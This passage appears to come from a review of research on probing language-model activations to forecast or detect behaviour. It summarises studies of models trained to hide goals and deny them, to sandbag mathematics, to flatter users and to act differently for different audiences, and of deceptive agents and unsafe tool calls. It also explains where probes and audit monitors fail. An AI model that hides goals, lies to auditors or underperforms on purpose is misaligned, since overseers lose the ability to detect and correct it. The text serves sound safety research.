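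4. Fit a formula that multiplies each activation (a) by a weight (w), adds up the results and turns the total into a probability (p).
5. Freeze the formula and compare its forecasts with the labels for 100 prompts kept out of training.

The probability comes from the same formula as in Chen and colleagues' forecasts of fine-tuning, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), but z is now a weighted sum of activations:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

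If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant b of −0.3, z would be 0.8. The probe would then forecast a 69% chance that the model complies.

Probes can detect behavior that is under way, such as a lie in the answer a model is writing, or forecast behavior that has not happened yet. A probe that detects behavior well may still forecast it poorly. When Kortukov and colleagues trained a probe only on activations from final answers, where the behavior was already present, its forecasts during the reasoning were much less accurate. The difference shrank as the final answer approached.

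Identifying a lasting motive is harder than detecting a behavior or forecasting an action. A model motivated by users' approval might flatter one user and work carefully for another, so a probe for flattery would pick up only part of the motive. A forecast that a model will refuse a request does not show whether the model would refuse to protect other people, to follow a rule, to get a good score or for some other reason.

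### Forecasts made during reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the model and the behavior, the probes were right 64 to 91% of the time about whether the behavior was more likely than not, and they exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. The probes' probability estimates were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for realistic requests and by 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions about matters such as wealth and self-preservation. Some of this error comes from the labels, which are estimates based on ten attempts. When the true probability is 0.5, such an estimate is off by about 0.12 on average.

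Small chance differences in wording can change what a model does next. For one prompt, a model had a 70% chance of complying when its response began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance when it began "Alright, so I need to." When the researchers repeated prompts, between 23 and 88% of them led to different outcomes, depending on the model and the behavior. No forecast made before the reasoning starts could be right about every response to such a prompt.

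The forecasts were accurate enough for the researchers to use them to steer behavior. They had a model write several versions of each sentence and kept the one after which the probe's forecast for a behavior was lowest. With this method, one model sided with users who were in the wrong 14% of the time, down from 70%. Keeping the version with the highest forecast instead raised the rate to 94%.

However, the researchers compared the probes only with random guesses and with always predicting the average, neither of which uses the model's reasoning. Someone who read the reasoning might forecast as well as a probe. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They trained a copy of a reasoning model to forecast, from one example of the original model's reasoning, how likely that model was to give the same answer again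 and how much removing part of the prompt would change the answer. The problems involved mathematics, factual claims and logic.

The trained copy forecast more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. The reasoning therefore contains information that ordinary reading misses. But the forecasts were worse when Levy and colleagues trained only a small output layer and left the rest of the copy unchanged. This is close to what an ordinary probe does, so simple probes may miss information that a larger forecaster could use.

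### Forecasts made before the first word

A forecast would be more useful if it came before the model wrote anything. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tested this approach on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the model's activations over each answer. They then trained a second network to predict these averages from the model's activations while it read the prompt.

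The best version explained 88% of the variance in average activations for new prompts from the same collection of conversations. Without further training, it explained 76% for prompts from a catalog of unexpected AI behavior and 72% for prompts that test whether models follow instructions. These figures are not comparable with the fifth of the variance in human behavior that intentions explain, because an answer's average activations also reflect things like its subject and language, which are easy to guess from the prompt.

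He and Jiralerspong therefore tested whether the forecasts also contained information about unwanted behavior, including deception and encouragement of self-harm. They trained probes on the activations from real answers, then applied them to the forecast activations. These probes predicted the behavior better than a probe that used only the prompt's activations, although some of the gains were small. The behavior labels came from an AI model and were not extensively checked against human judgments.

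Activations from a different model worked almost as well. With 100,000 training prompts, Qwen3.5's own activations explained 86% of the variance in its average answer activations, and those of an older model, Qwen2.5, explained 81%. For Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 85% with its own activations and 82% with Qwen2.5's. The forecasting network was trained on the target model's answers, so it could learn that model's general habits. But most of what it needed for a new prompt was evidently in the prompt, and another model's activations captured it. The small advantage of a model's own activations matters most for learning how its motives differ from those of other models.

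### Do the results carry over to other settings?

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied unsafe tool calls, which are harmful requests to other software. A model can refuse in words and still propose such a call, so its text alone does not reliably indicate what it will do. They trained probes on the model's activations from just before it responded.

The probes did clearly better than chance at distinguishing responses with unsafe calls from the rest, when the two groups are weighted equally. In plain accuracy, though, the probes for two of the three models did worse than always predicting no unsafe call. One of those two models made only two unsafe calls in 2,560 responses, too few to judge its probe.

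Bonás and colleagues also calculated which pattern of activations went with unsafe calls. Strengthening or weakening that pattern usually changed the model's behavior, including in languages not used in the calculation. But in a new language, one model showed the full effect and another only about half, and transfer between Spanish and Portuguese worked much better than transfer involving English or Hindi. Labels from a compressed copy of a model, which stores its weights less precisely, worked about as well as those from the original.

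Transfer to larger models was the least reliable. The effects ranged from slight to very large, and in one large model, a pattern calculated from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls more than the transferred pattern did. So if altering a pattern in a model's activations changes its behavior, that does not by itself show that the pattern represents the behavior.

### When harmful actions are rare

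Even if a probe works equally well everywhere, most of its alarms can be false when the behavior is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A million actions include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. That makes about 10,100 flags, and fewer than 1% of them are right. The general formula is:

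share of flags that are right = (c × h) ÷ (c × h + f × (1 − h))

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the probe catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, c is always 90%.

| Harmful actions | False-alarm rate | Flags per million actions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% |
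| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 190 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 18,900 | 48% |

The probe in the first row is still useful for screening. A flagged action is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a slower, more careful check has to cover only 10,100 actions instead of a million. If that second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would leave about 181 flags, 81 of them correct. In practice, whatever leads the probe to flag a harmless action may lead the second check to flag it too.

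Reducing false alarms usually means catching fewer harmful actions, and the loss can be large. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents. Its AUC was 0.979, which means it would score a random deceptive case higher than a random non-deceptive one about 98% of the time. Yet it caught only 57% of the deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 19% at a rate of 1%. With a catch rate of 19%, the probe in the first row would produce about 10,000 flags, of which 19 would be correct.

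The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what the agents had done. The probe could therefore detect deception in the records without access to Gemini's internals.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers test whether internals can reveal a motive by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how answers were scored during training. The teams could use several techniques, so their success does not show how much the internals contributed.

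Sheshadri and colleagues measured that contribution directly. They trained each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behavior. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

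The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58% without reading or altering the target's internals. Tools that did read or alter internals raised success from 40% to 47% on average when the target had learned its behavior from documents describing that behavior and had been trained less effectively against confessing. When the training against confessing was more effective, they slightly reduced success.

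The internals sometimes provided a useful clue. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in eight when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often label, such as "AI governance." But with the best questioning tools, it succeeded in 15 runs. The investigator often failed to use the tools it had, followed false leads from them, or saw a relevant feature without working out what it meant. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same information.

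Probes do better when an auditor already suspects a particular goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so its wording could not show whether a model was lying. The researchers had trained the probes mainly on simpler falsehoods, in which a model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation.

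The probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. For the other three, it was 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63. The researchers also tried a simpler method, adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

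A hidden goal may also be detectable only in some contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to users of the free version. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. A developer who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing, even with full access to the model's internals. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

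### Planted and natural behavior

Experiments that plant behaviors in models may make internals seem more informative than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but how easily researchers could read a quirk from the internals still depended heavily on the training method. The quirks were often harder to read when the researchers mixed them into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an unwanted motive would develop.

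Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the names of two parameters, "max" and "min," misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given change to the prompt would substantially alter the behavior. They always gave it the conversation, and sometimes also gave it one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. For Gemma 3, the tools changed AUC by between −0.012 and 0.004 across all the settings they tried. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

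Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviors are easier to find because they leave traces unrelated to the prompt. If the concept of submarines shows up in the activations during a conversation about gardening, an auditor knows what to investigate. Natural behavior often depends on something in the prompt, so the auditor finds the same concepts in the activations as in the text.

### Does a probe read what its name suggests?

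A probe for deception may respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on honest text such as sarcasm, recitation and translation, and the probes flagged some of it as deceptive. Training data can also make it unclear what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model always answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on those answers could be detecting either one.

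A correlate can be good enough for forecasting as long as it keeps accompanying the behavior. It becomes a problem when the situation changes or when someone treats the probe's score as evidence of a motive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing one frozen probe under several conditions, because a probe retrained for each condition may learn something different. Researchers can also alter the activations a probe relies on and see whether the behavior changes. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together, so neither test can replace the other.

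A deeper difficulty is that researchers cannot label a motive by reading a model's output, as they can a refusal. Gupta and colleagues note that intention in AI systems has no agreed definition. Planting a goal in a model, so that researchers know the label in advance, may not solve this, because *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

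This may explain why the probe did poorly (AUC 0.63) on one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models, which its makers had trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal when they asked. Blaming the label could excuse any probe failure, but their explanation has some independent support, since the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. Even so, planted goals provide only indirect evidence about motives that develop by themselves.

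### What the readable features leave out

The features researchers can read may also miss the part of the computation that matters. The tools Karvonen and colleagues tested usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's plain-language descriptions of activations included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behavior. As with the simulated computer chip, a complete recording of a system's activity does not by itself explain how the system works.

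Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The connection may lie in the weights, where reading the activations could not reveal it. It may be present in the activations in a form that current tools cannot extract. Or the AI models using the tools may need better instructions. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate predictions in their test could be, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the change.

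They also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behavior just as well. The training therefore provided no evidence that a model can use private knowledge of its own internals.

Anyone with access to a model can usually change the prompt and see what happens instead of relying on these predictions. Internals would be most useful where such an experiment is impossible, but in those cases nobody can check whether the tool is right. An example is finding out whether a model behaved well only because of a suspicion that never appeared in its output.
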